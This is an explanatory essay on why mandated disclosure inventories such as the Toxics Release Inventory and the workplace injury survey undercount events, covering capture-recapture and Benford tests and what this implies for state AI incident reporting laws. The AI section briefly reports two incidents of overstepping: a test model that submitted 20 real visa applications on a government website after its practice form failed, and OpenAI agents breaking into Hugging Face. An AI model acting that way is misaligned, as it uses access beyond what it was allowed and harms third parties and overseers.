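# Why mandated disclosure inventories undercount, and what that implies for AI incident reporting

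## What the inventories are and how an event gets into one

A mandated disclosure inventory is a collection of reports that the law requires companies or other bodies to make about themselves. For example, factories report the chemicals they release, and employers report their workers' injuries. Governments rely on these inventories because inspectors cannot be everywhere and because the reporting body usually knows the most about the event, though it often also has reasons not to report it. Researchers who check inventories against other evidence have repeatedly found that they undercount. An inventory's undercount is the difference between the true number or amount and what the inventory shows. Its completeness is the share of reportable events that it includes.

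In January 2026 California became the first US state to require the developers of the most powerful AI models to report dangerous incidents, and New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. These AI inventories are too new for anyone to have measured what they miss. For older inventories, such measurements go back decades, and much of the evidence comes from three American ones: the Toxics Release Inventory, the workplace injury log and ClinicalTrials.gov.

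### Three older inventories

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a toxic gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed and injured thousands of people. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act requires manufacturers to estimate each year how much of each listed chemical they emitted to air, land and water, or sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, and to report the estimates to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and their state. *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program* (Peach, 1991), testimony for the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, describes the rule at that time. It applied to manufacturers with ten or more full-time employees that made, imported or processed over 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or used over 10,000 pounds. The list held just over 300 chemicals. More than 19,000 facilities reported emissions of about 6.2 billion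 pounds for 1988. The EPA puts the figures in a public database because Congress wanted citizens to use them to press companies to pollute less. Early signs suggested this could work. One large chemical company, listed in the 1987 inventory as a top air polluter, planned to cut its emissions by almost 90 percent by 1992.

Workplace injuries enter the national statistics through two documents, an employer's log and a government survey. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers log work-related injuries and illnesses according to criteria set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers to report their cases in the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII). Federal law requires these employers to respond. They must also describe the worker and the circumstances whenever someone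 missed at least one day of work after the day of the injury. The survey is the only comprehensive national source on these injuries, according to *An update on SOII undercount research activities* (Gunter, 2016), so a case that employers leave out of it is missing from the main figures that policymakers use. An employer may never log the case, or may log it and then omit it from the survey.

ClinicalTrials.gov is the world's largest register of clinical trials. Researchers had known for decades that the results of many trials were never fully published, which gives doctors a skewed picture if the missing trials are the disappointing ones. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 was meant to limit this selective publishing (Medical Xpress, 2020). The sponsor of a covered trial (the company, university or agency responsible for it) must register it within 21 days of enrolling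 the first participant. The sponsor must then post the results, whether positive or negative, within 12 months of primary completion, which is roughly the day researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The Final Rule, a further regulation that took effect only in January 2017, specified which trials the law covers and what their sponsors must do. The FDA, which regulates medicines, oversees compliance.

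### AI incident reporting and the laws that require it

In an AI incident report, a developer tells an authority that one of its systems has caused harm or has behaved in a dangerous way that nobody intended. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

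California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers, the companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report critical safety incidents. These are largely events that kill, injure or do catastrophic damage. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also sets a limit of 72 hours. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives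 January 1, 2027 as the start date for most of that law, and the reporting section sets no later date of its own. All three states require developers to notify a suitable authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026). One aim of the toxics inventory is similar, but a plant's neighbours can read its emissions figures, whereas all three states exempt individual incident reports from their public records laws. The public will instead get a yearly anonymised summary, due from January 1, 2027 in California, from January 1, 2028 in New York and by January 1, 2029 in Illinois. As of December 2026, no state has had to publish a count. California's rules may change again, since Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state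 agencies in September 2026 to develop new AI safety rules, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring, education or biometric identification, to report serious incidents. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems inside regulated products. A separate duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025 to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The US Congress has passed no equivalent. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must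 disclose incidents immediately, and it appointed an official to design the process.

### Four steps between an event and a report

Whatever the subject, an event has to pass four steps before it appears in an inventory.

An event can enter an inventory only if the reporting rule covers it. A chemical plant with nine full-time employees did not have to report to the 1991 toxics inventory, even if it polluted as much as a larger one.

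Somebody at the reporting body must then notice or measure the event. A broken leg is easier to notice than a back that has been getting worse for a year. Washington State's researchers compared the injury survey with workers' compensation claims, which are records of payments to injured workers, and found that the survey captured fractures and bruises better than sprains, strains and illnesses.

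An event that someone notices still goes unreported if nobody recognises it as reportable. EPA officials told Peach's office that some factories buy a listed chemical under a trade name and wrongly conclude that the law does not apply to it. Gunter reports that employers whom four states interviewed about their injury records often made a similar mistake, using their state's workers' compensation definitions instead of OSHA's.

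Last, somebody must file the report. A company may know perfectly well what happened and what it owes, and still send nothing.

The number of reports is therefore a product:

reports = events × share covered × share noticed × share recognised × share filed

Each share is conditional, so it is measured only among the events that survived the previous step. The share filed, for instance, is the proportion filed among events that the rule covers and that somebody noticed and recognised as reportable. Suppose the four shares are 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, which are invented numbers, none of them alarmingly low. Here is what happens to 1,000 events, first with those shares and then with the share filed raised to 0.9.

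| Step | Share that passes | Events left | Events left if 0.9 are filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the rule | 0.8 | 800 | 800 |
| Noticed | 0.7 | 560 | 560 |
| Recognised as reportable | 0.8 | 448 | 448 |
| Filed | 0.6 | 269 | 403 |

Only 27% of events are recorded. If a regulator got companies to file 90% of the reports they knew they owed, which would be a very large improvement in honesty, the share would rise to just 40%. Even if companies filed all of them, it would reach only 45%, because 552 of the 1,000 events are lost before anyone decides whether to file. Recording more than half also requires improving an earlier step. If companies filed 90% of the reports they knew they owed and the share of events noticed rose from 70% to 90%, the total would reach 52%.

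In the same table, the inventory holds 27% of all the events that happened and 34% of the 800 events that the rule covers. The second figure is the inventory's completeness. A reader who sees either figure without its denominator can easily mistake it for the other. A legislature can also raise completeness without learning about any more events, by narrowing the rule to the events companies already report.

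The formula is an accounting tool and does not predict what will happen if a regulator changes one share, because the other shares may change too. If a company installs better monitoring, for example, the extra events it notices may be the ambiguous ones, which its staff are less likely to recognise as reportable. The formula also holds only if every report describes a real event that belongs in the inventory, and some reports do not.

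### Four kinds of gap, and who has broken the rule

Counting events this way hides some differences in what is missing. The simplest gap is a nonreporter, a body that owes reports and files none. Peach estimated, from data that 39 states supplied, that at least 36 percent of the facilities required to report to the toxics inventory for 1988 had not done so. As a rough check, if the 19,000 or so facilities that did report were the other 64 percent, about 10,700 were absent, which fits a separate estimate of at least 10,000 by the EPA and the states. Checking the reports on file won't reveal these facilities, so someone has to find them from outside the inventory.

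A missing event is one left out of the records of an organization that does report. EPA reviewers found facilities that had filed for some of their chemicals and not for others. In Washington State, researchers asked 103 workplaces about 171 compensation claims that seemed to be missing from the injury survey. They traced 78 of the claims to errors in the employer's log and 25 to errors in filling out the survey. Another 60 resulted from differences between the two systems, as when an injury qualified for compensation but the employer did not think OSHA's rules made it a case with days away from work. Some of those 60 were not actually missing from the survey, so an apparent gap between two records can be partly an effect of how they are compared.

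An amount is understated when a report exists but its figure is too low. This matters most for pollution, where an inventory could in principle hold a report from every plant and still show half the true emissions. The four-step formula would count such an inventory as complete, so for amounts it needs a fifth factor, the share of the true quantity that reporters write down. For the toxics inventory of 1991, nobody knew that share. The EPA's regional offices had reviewed data from 27 of more than 19,000 facilities and had found both underestimates and overestimates.

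Because some reports arrive late, an inventory's completeness depends on the date of the count. A trial whose results appear 20 months after primary completion is missing in month 15 and present in month 21. How much a delay matters depends on what the report is for. A late trial result is still useful to someone reviewing the evidence on a drug three years later, but a late warning about an AI model that is still running may be worth very little.

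A scope gap differs from the other four kinds because the rule never required a report, so an event can be missing without anyone having done anything wrong. FDAAA TrialsTracker monitors whether sponsors post their trial results, and its *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* notes that the 2007 law covers only "a narrow subgroup of trials". In a prominent AI case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, though OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. If the break-in never appears in California's summaries, the legislature would have to change the law, since fining OpenAI for not reporting it to the state would make no sense.

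Under the AI laws, an incident can be covered by a reporting rule and still be missing from the inventory without anyone having broken the rule. A factory that fails to file a required report to the toxics inventory breaks the law even if it has never heard of the inventory. California's 15-day deadline, by contrast, starts when the developer discovers the incident, so if nobody at the company ever does, no deadline passes. New York and Illinois are somewhat stricter, since their 72 hours can begin once a developer has learned facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company that has those facts cannot easily excuse itself by saying that no one drew the conclusion, but a company that never collected them still has an excuse.

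## How missing reports are counted, and how partial counts mislead

To measure how complete an inventory is, researchers need evidence from outside it. The best they can usually get is a second record of the same events, made by someone other than the reporter. Even a record with many gaps is useful, because the overlap between two incomplete lists helps researchers estimate how many events are missing from both.

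### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Suppose an injury log lists 400 injuries in a year, insurance claims list 300, and 150 injuries are in both. Counting each injury once gives 400 + 300 − 150 = 550. This is a minimum, since some injuries may be in neither record.

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many. It comes partly from wildlife biology, where researchers catch some fish, mark them, put them back and then check what share of a later catch carries marks. With injuries, an entry in the log takes the place of the mark. Half of the 300 claims are also in the log. If the claims are a fair sample of all injuries, the log must contain about half of all injuries, so its 400 entries imply a total of 800. The general formula is

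N = A × B / overlap

where A and B are the lengths of the two lists. Here 400 × 300 / 150 = 800. The log is 50% complete, the claims file is 37.5% complete, and 250 injuries are in neither.

In a fair sample, an injury in the log is no more likely to lead to a claim than an injury outside it. Statisticians call this independence. Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, give several reasons to doubt it when both records depend on employers. In some workplaces, the same person may fill out the government's injury survey and file the compensation claims. Employers who apply compensation rules to the survey leave the same injuries out of both. And an injury that a worker never reports to a supervisor will almost never appear in either record.

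Habits like these increase the overlap between the two lists, which lowers the estimate. If the true number of injuries is 1,000, the log holds 40% of them. If the lists were independent, the log would also hold 40% of the 300 claims, or 120. But because the same people supply both lists, the overlap is 150, and the formula gives 800 injuries, which is 200 too low.

Two lists alone cannot show how strong this dependence is. Researchers can only work out what different strengths would imply. They express the strength as an odds ratio: the odds that a logged injury leads to a claim, divided by the odds that an unlogged one does. An odds ratio of 1 means independence. The number of injuries in neither list is

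missed by both = odds ratio × (log only × claims only) / both

In the example, 250 injuries are only in the log, 150 are only in the claims and 150 are in both, so the number missed by both lists is 250 times the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 3 gives a total of 1,300 injuries and makes the log 31% complete. An odds ratio of 5 gives a total of 1,800 and makes the log 22% complete. All these totals fit the two lists perfectly, so choosing among them requires a third list or an assumption.

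Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If researchers don't realise that "Bob" in one file is "Robert" in the other, they undercount the overlap. Failing to recognise 30 of the 150 shared injuries would raise the estimate from 800 to 1,000.

A Norwegian study of deaths at work, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, offers some reassurance about the method. Its estimates from two lists agreed, within statistical uncertainty, with the number of deaths found in four registers. But deaths are much easier to recognise than back injuries, and a death missing from all four registers would not have affected the agreement.

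### Matching the injury survey to compensation claims

The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses has had more of this kind of scrutiny than most inventories. Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, matched individual people in the Michigan survey to workers' compensation records for 1999 to 2001. They kept to injuries with more than seven days off work, because Michigan employers did not have to report shorter ones to the compensation system. In an average year, after weighting the survey's sample to represent the whole state, they found this:

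| Where the injury appears | Injuries per year |
|---|---|
| Survey and compensation records | 13,685 |
| Survey only | 17,115 |
| Compensation records only | 48,579 |
| Neither (estimated) | 15,654 |

The survey therefore held 39% of the injuries that appeared in at least one record, and 32% once the estimate for the last row is included. That estimate depends on how one applies the formula. Rosenman and colleagues made separate estimates for groups of similar injuries and facilities, which added up to about 95,000. Putting the pooled counts directly into N = A × B / overlap would give about 140,000.

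Their best-known conclusion is that Michigan had about 869,000 work injuries and illnesses a year, three times the official 282,000. They divided the official total for all cases by the 32% they had found for cases with more than a week off work. This assumes that the survey misses small injuries as often as serious ones, which they could not check person by person. Their rougher comparison, company by company, suggested that the survey included about 74% of all known cases. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that reports from the same company in different databases are about the same people. Even so, older checks of employers' own records had also found that employers left out lost-workday cases two to three times as often as cases in general. So the 32% is decent evidence about serious injuries, but the factor of three for all injuries is much less certain.

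Boden and Ozonoff did a similar match in six other states for 1998 to 2001. In Oregon, the compensation system had 106,585 lost-time injuries, the survey had 75,978, and 59,499 were in both. That gives an estimated total of about 136,000, which makes the survey 56% complete. Across the six states, they estimate that the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries and that about 69,000 were in neither source. These figures assume that the two sources are independent. The table gives their estimates of completeness, with the survey's recalculated for stronger dependence between the sources.

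| State | Compensation claims (independent) | Survey (independent) | Survey (odds ratio 3) | Survey (odds ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 53% | 52% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 73% | 71% |
| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 43% | 37% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 58% | 53% |

Dependence between the sources matters a great deal in New Mexico but hardly at all in Washington, whose claims system is so complete that few injuries could be missing from both. Some weak evidence suggests that the true dependence is strong. A survey of Oregon's population suggested that 61% of work injuries in 2002 led to a compensation claim, and Boden and Ozonoff get a figure that low for Oregon only with an odds ratio of 5. The evidence is weak because the population survey also counted injuries with no time off work,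 which workers claim for less often.

Congress then paid the Bureau of Labor Statistics to investigate further. Boden's *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses: Sensitivity Analysis* estimates that the survey contained between 42% and 49% of California injuries with at least four days away from work in 2007 and 2008. Of the assumptions Boden varied, dependence between the sources changed the estimate most. Gunter reports that Washington State's own researchers found about 70% of eligible compensation claims from 2002 to 2011 in the survey, and that the missing share grew slightly over the decade.

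### Why the estimates disagree

Wiatrowski (2014), in *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, a review for the Bureau, reports that matching studies put the undercount anywhere from 20% to 70%, while some other research found it to be small. Part of this spread is probably real. Boden and Ozonoff got 51% in New Mexico and 76% in West Virginia, even though they used one method throughout and the survey's rules are the same in every state.

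But the counting method also affects the estimate, as in Washington. In Boden and Ozonoff's data for 1998 to 2001, the survey contained 52% of the state's compensation claims. The state's researchers found about 70% for the following decade. The two studies covered different years and also used different rules for deciding which claims the survey should have contained.

Survey and claims data are hard to match because the survey samples individual workplaces, while compensation systems usually record claims by company. Suppose a restaurant chain has 20 branches in a state and the survey includes one of them. Claims from the other 19 are missing from the survey because it didn't cover those branches. Nestoriak and Pierce, in *Comparing Injury Data from Administrative and Survey Sources*, point out that researchers must separate these claims from the ones an employer failed to report, which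 requires accurate employer information. Rosenman and colleagues relied on company names, addresses and tax numbers. Boden and Ozonoff thought such data could not reliably tell branches apart, so they used each company's employment figures to estimate how many claims came from branches outside the sample. They suspect that this difference in method helps explain why Michigan's survey looked so much worse than those of their six states.

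The two systems also record what happened to the worker differently. California's compensation records do not give the number of days away from work, so researchers must infer it from benefit payments. About 14% of the state's lost-time claims involved a permanent partial disability with no temporary benefits on record. These workers may have missed anywhere from no work to weeks of it. Boden ran the analysis with and without these claims.

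Injuries can also be missing from the survey because of timing, without anyone concealing them. The survey starts collecting data soon after the year ends, so a December injury, or one whose claim the employer is contesting, may not be in the log yet. One of the Bureau's matching projects found that the survey was less likely to include claims filed after the survey year had closed.

Differences between the two systems also accounted for about 35% of the unmatched claims covered in Washington's interviews with employers. If that proportion held for every unmatched claim in the state, the survey's 70% would rise to almost 80%. This is only a rough estimate, because the interviews were meant to collect reasons, not to measure how common each one is. Dependence between the sources causes the opposite error, making the survey look more complete than it is.

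The studies therefore do not support a single national figure, but they make it hard to believe that the official survey was close to complete for injuries that kept people off work. Boden and Ozonoff cite an analysis that did not rely on matching and reached a similar result. It used the National Health Interview Survey, which asks households about their health, and estimated injury rates in private industry at 1.4 times the official ones. That would make the official survey about 70% complete.

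### Testing the reported figures

Capture-recapture needs two lists of the same events, and a second list rarely exists for pollution. Nobody but the plant is likely to record how much nitric acid it releases each year. Researchers can still check whether the reported figures look accurate.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) checked the Toxics Release Inventory in two ways. One was to compare the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Large reported drops did not always come with similar drops at the monitors. This is worrying, but monitor readings don't separate one source's emissions from another's. If a plant halves its lead emissions while another source nearby doubles its own, the monitor may show no change even though the plant reported honestly. Wind and distance also affect the readings. Instruments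 at a plant's own fence line come closer to measuring what that plant emits.

Their other test looks only at first digits. In many collections of numbers that range over several orders of magnitude, the first digit is much more often 1 than 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit d:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and only 4.6% for 9. Steady growth shows why small first digits are so common. An amount that grows by 10% a year takes more than seven years to go from 1,000 to 2,000, and its first digit is 1 until it gets there. It goes from 9,000 to 10,000 in just over a year. People who make up numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern.

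Benford's law predicts that first digits become steadily rarer from 1 to 9, but accurate data do not always follow it. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore compared reported emissions with concentrations measured by monitors. When a chemical's measured concentrations showed this pattern, they expected its reported emissions to show a similar one. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not, so de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate emissions estimates for these two chemicals.

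The test can show, at most, that the reported figures are not accurate. It cannot identify a plant that misreported, or show whether the reported total is too high or too low. It also cannot show intent, because honest rounding can disturb the digits. Emission factors, the standard figures that plants use to estimate pollution they have not measured, can do the same if many similar plants arrive at similar estimates.

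Passing the test would prove even less. If every plant reported exactly half of its true emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant doesn't change the pattern. Missing reports wouldn't change it either, unless the nonreporters' emissions differed systematically from everyone else's. The test is good at picking out chemicals that deserve a closer look, and it needs only the reports already on file, but it is almost no use for judging how complete the inventory is.

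### What companies later correct

Sometimes reporters reveal an undercount themselves by correcting an earlier figure. Cohen and Rouen (2025) examined 900 disclosures of greenhouse gas emissions by 276 of the largest US companies, which later restated 60% of them. Understatements were more common than overstatements and, on average, more than twice as large. Over about a decade, the understatements totaled 265 million tons, as much as Taiwan emitted in 2020.

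Versions of this research differ in their samples and totals. *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* (Harvey, 2025) describes the version published in *Nature Climate Change* in November 2025, which covered 724 companies and found that 58% of their estimates later changed. Another summary by Cohen and Rouen puts the unreported emissions at more than 135 million tons. The share of figures revised seems more reliable than the tonnage.

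No federal law required these disclosures, so they do not form an inventory in the sense used here. According to Rouen and Cohen, California now requires them from companies that do business in the state and have over $1 billion in revenue, with a first deadline of June 30, 2026. Companies that must report may be more careful than those that volunteer, or they may have more information they want to withhold.

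Cohen and Rouen argue that the lopsided revisions suggest some of the misstatements were not errors, since random errors should fall about equally on both sides. That is reasonable, but honest mistakes can be lopsided too, because it is easier to forget a warehouse than to report one that doesn't exist.

Revisions also reveal only the mistakes that a company finds and admits. A company that never checks its old figures never restates them, so its record looks free of errors. Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues, in *Emissions restatements after the SEC's request for public input on climate-related disclosures*, found that US public companies restated their emissions more often, and by larger amounts, after the Securities and Exchange Commission asked for comments on climate disclosure in March 2021. Private companies, which the Commission does not oversee, showed no comparable rise. Public companies'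 old figures are unlikely to have suddenly become worse, so the companies had probably started checking them.

Even a correction can mislead. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2025), in *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting*, found that companies selectively restated past emissions after mergers, acquisitions and sales, in ways that made the trend look better. Suppose a company reported 100 tons last year and 108 this year, an 8% rise. If it revises last year's figure to 120, this year's 108 becomes a 10% fall.

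### When reporting changes and the world does not

An incomplete inventory can still show trends correctly if it misses the same share of events every year. If that share changes, it distorts the trend. For example, if 1,000 events happen every year but the share reported falls from 60% to 40%, reports fall from 600 to 400, a one-third drop that could be mistaken for an improvement.

Reports can also rise while events fall. If events fall from 1,000 to 800 while completeness rises from 40% to 60%, reports rise from 400 to 480. A regulator who made workplaces safer and got employers to report better could therefore see a 20% increase in reported injuries. California's first two yearly summaries of AI incidents will be hard to compare for the same reason. More reports could mean that models have become more dangerous, or that developers have become better at noticing what their models do.

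The American injury survey may have had a long episode of this kind. Its count of injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 6.8 million in 1992 to 4.4 million in 2003. Officials took the decline as a sign that workplaces were getting safer. But the decline sped up twice, in 1995 and 2001, according to a regression that estimates when the trend changed. The count fell by 0.5% a year before 1995, by 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2000, and by 8.3% a year after that.

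Both bends occur near changes in the recordkeeping rules. In 1995 OSHA began asking employers to send in their injury data by mail or electronically. The earlier rules had provided for inspectors to see the records on site. In 2002 OSHA changed the definitions of a recordable injury or illness, mostly by narrowing them. Employers fill out the survey early in the following year, so the new definitions may already have affected the figures for 2001. A narrower definition can reduce the count without making reporting less complete, but on a graph the drop looks the same as a loss of completeness.

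Wiatrowski (2004), in *Occupational injury and illness*, wrote that comparing figures from before and after 2002 is challenging. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Recordkeeping changes affect the Occupational Injury and Illness data* warns that the records reflect employers' understanding of the rules as well as the year's injuries.

If the slow trend of 1992 to 1994 had continued, the count would have fallen by about 408,000. It fell by 2.4 million, so the rule changes would account for about 2 million of that, or 83%. Other records also suggest that a good part of the decline came from changes in counting rather than fewer injuries. Hospital emergency departments treated an estimated 3.3 million work injuries in 1996 and 3.4 million in 2003. Deaths at work, which the Bureau counts separately from several sources, fell by only 8.3% between 1992 and 2003.

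The 83% figure is much too precise, though. It rests on a trend drawn through three years, and the 95% confidence interval for that trend runs from a fall of 3.05% a year to a rise of 2.05%. If cases were already falling by 3.05% a year, that trend alone would have removed almost 2 million cases by 2003, leaving little of the decline to attribute to the rule changes. When the analysis uses injury rates instead of counts, the change in trend in 2001 is no longer statistically significant. A recession also began in 2001, and manufacturing, a dangerous sector, was losing workers. The rule changes probably produced a large share of the decline, but these data are not enough to determine how large.

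Employers also changed how they handled injuries. Cases with days away from work fell by 43.6% between 1992 and 2003, while cases in which the worker stayed on with lighter duties or a different job became more common. Some of the apparent decline in severe injuries may therefore reflect employers reassigning injured workers instead of giving them time off.

### Why a careful reporter can look worse

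The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between reporters. For example, one factory might have 50 injuries and record 90% of them, for a published count of 45. Another of equal size might have 100 injuries and record 30%, for a count of 30. The first factory has half as many injuries, but its published count is 50% higher, so a customer, journalist or inspector who relies on the counts will target the wrong factory. Counts rank two reporters in the wrong order whenever the one with fewer events records a larger share of them and the shares differ by a larger factor than the events do.

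Completeness varies enough to distort comparisons. Boden and Ozonoff estimate that the survey was 76% complete in West Virginia and 55% complete in Washington. If the two states had the same true rate of lost-time injuries, West Virginia's published rate would be 38% higher than Washington's. Boden warns that a higher rate in one state may mean more hazardous conditions or just better reporting. Completeness also varies with workplace size. According to Gunter, Washington workplaces with more than 1,000 employees reported the highest share of their compensation claims to the survey. This exaggerates the danger of large workplaces relative to smaller ones.

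Injuries may be missed more often among workers with less secure jobs. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* matched two registers, with 70,063 and 44,075 injuries, and found 31,189 in both. It estimates that 22.6% of injuries to workers in precarious employment were in neither register, compared with 15% for those in standard jobs. If both groups had the same true injury rate, the rate calculated from the combined registers would be about 9% lower for precarious workers.

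Dividing each group's count by its completeness would correct such comparisons, but each group needs its own completeness figure. Rosenman and colleagues estimated that the Michigan survey contained 59% of serious injuries in wholesale trade and only 10% in transport, communications and electrical services. Multiplying every industry's count by three, based on the state average, would make the wholesale figure 77% too high and still leave out more than two thirds of the injuries in transport, communications and electrical services.

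## Events the rules leave out

Every reporting rule has a threshold, the size, harm or other condition above which a report becomes compulsory. Legislators need one so that companies don't have to report trivial events, such as a spilled teaspoon of solvent. But a threshold limits what readers can learn from an inventory even when every company obeys the law. It can also distort trends, because events that slip below the threshold drop out of the figures even though they still happen.

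### Thresholds for toxic releases

Under the original thresholds of the Toxics Release Inventory, a plant must report a chemical if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of it or uses 10,000 pounds, regardless of how much it releases. A plant that uses 9,000 pounds of a solvent and lets all of it evaporate doesn't have to report, while a plant that uses 11,000 pounds and releases 10 pounds does. This is practical because a plant can look up how much it bought but often has to estimate how much it emitted.

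The rule also left out whole sectors, among which Peach listed oil and gas extraction, mining, industrial dry cleaning and farming. Federal facilities were exempt, although the EPA knew of about 850 that had to comply with other federal environmental laws. The chemical list left out most farm pesticides, as well as coke oven emissions, a known or possible cause of cancer. The EPA could add industries and chemicals on its own, but it needed Congress to extend the rule to federal facilities and plants with fewer than 10 employees.

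The inventory later grew to cover more than 600 chemicals, along with federal facilities, metal and coal mines, power plants that burn coal or oil, and hazardous waste sites. Each addition reduced what the rules left out, but it also raised the reported total without any increase in pollution, so a reliable trend can include only the industries and chemicals covered from the start.

### Plants that drop below the threshold

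Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent in one year and releases 2,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and again releases 2,000. It no longer has to report, so its releases in the inventory fall from 2,000 pounds to zero, and the plant appears to have stopped releasing the solvent.

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated how much of this happens in Massachusetts, where state law requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. The state's form also has an optional question about why a plant stopped reporting on a chemical. According to an earlier version of the study, in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), plants stopped reporting on a chemical 3,758 times between 1990 and 1999 and gave a reason in 1,271 of those cases. In 66% of the answers,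 the plant was still using the chemical, but in an amount below the threshold. In fewer than 5%, it had eliminated the chemical without a substitute.

Bennear used these answers to predict why the other plants had stopped reporting, based on each plant's distance from the threshold, its releases, its industry and the year. Because nobody recorded what plants released after they stopped reporting, she calculated the trend in on-site releases under three assumptions.

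| Assumed releases of plants that dropped below the threshold | Fall in on-site releases, 1990 to 1999 | Share of the reported fall that is an illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, as the inventory implies | 75.7% | None |
| Falling by about 20% a year, like those of reporting plants | 68.2% | 10% |
| Constant at the last reported amount | 43.1% | 43% |

Bennear's best-known result, that up to 40% of the reported decline may be due to the thresholds, comes from the worst case, in which these plants never improve again. That assumption is extreme but not absurd, since in 287 cases a plant dropped below the threshold and later had to report again, with releases averaging 796 pounds more than when it had stopped. The middle assumption still seems more plausible for on-site releases, and under it only a tenth of the reported decline is illusory. For total releases, which include waste sent elsewhere,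 the equivalent assumption makes about a third of the decline from 1991 to 1999 illusory, because those amounts were falling more slowly. Counting only the plants that said they had dropped below the threshold reduces the worst case for on-site releases to 17%. Pollution in Massachusetts therefore almost certainly fell a great deal, though by less than the inventory suggests.

Comparisons between plants are even less reliable. Bennear sorted plants into four groups by their total releases and found that, in the worst case, 45% were in the wrong group. Up to 66% of the plants that seemed to be in the cleanest quarter belonged in a dirtier one, and up to 24% of those that seemed to be in the dirtiest quarter belonged in a cleaner one. If only the plants that gave a reason are counted, these last two figures fall to 33% and 7%. Readers can therefore use the inventory with some confidence to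 identify the worst polluters, but a plant may rank among the cleanest only because it uses slightly less than 10,000 pounds of a chemical. The percentages may not apply outside Massachusetts, because the average plant there reported about 23,000 pounds of releases, compared with 166,000 in the rest of the country.

### An exemption that hid PFAS

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that persist in the environment, and some stay in the human body for years. Congress added 172 of them to the inventory from 2020, with a reporting threshold of only 100 pounds. The EPA received 89 reports, from 38 facilities, according to its *Changes to Reporting Requirements for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2023). The law firm Kelley Drye estimates that about 120,000 facilities handle or may release PFAS. That figure doesn't measure how much was missing, because many of these facilities are presumably too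 small or in the wrong sector to have to report, but 38 is still very few.

One reason was an older exemption for small concentrations. A plant could ignore a listed chemical that made up less than a set share, generally 1%, of a mixture it bought. A plant that processed 100,000 pounds of a coating containing 0.5% of a listed PFAS handled 500 pounds of the chemical, five times the 100-pound threshold, but could count it as zero. Its supplier did not have to mention such a small concentration either, so the plant might not have known the chemical was there. The exemption made some sense when thresholds were in the tens of thousands of pounds, because small concentrations rarely added up to that much, but combined with a 100-pound threshold it cancelled most of what Congress had tried to achieve.

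The EPA ended the exemption for PFAS starting with the 2024 reporting year and expected between 623 and 2,015 additional full reports a year as a result. For 2023, the last year under the old rules, it counted 168 forms from 61 facilities. If that forecast is right, the old rules let companies legally omit roughly 80% to 90% of the reports.

The EPA estimated that a wider rule would cost $3.3 million to $10.7 million in the first year and $1.6 million to $5.1 million a year after that, or about $5,300 per additional report at first and $2,500 later. Most of the public comments on the proposal were about these estimates, and most of those said they were too low.

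### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state AI laws have one threshold for developers and another for events. The developer threshold resembles the one for chemicals because it depends on how much computing power goes into a model, not on what the model can do. California encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

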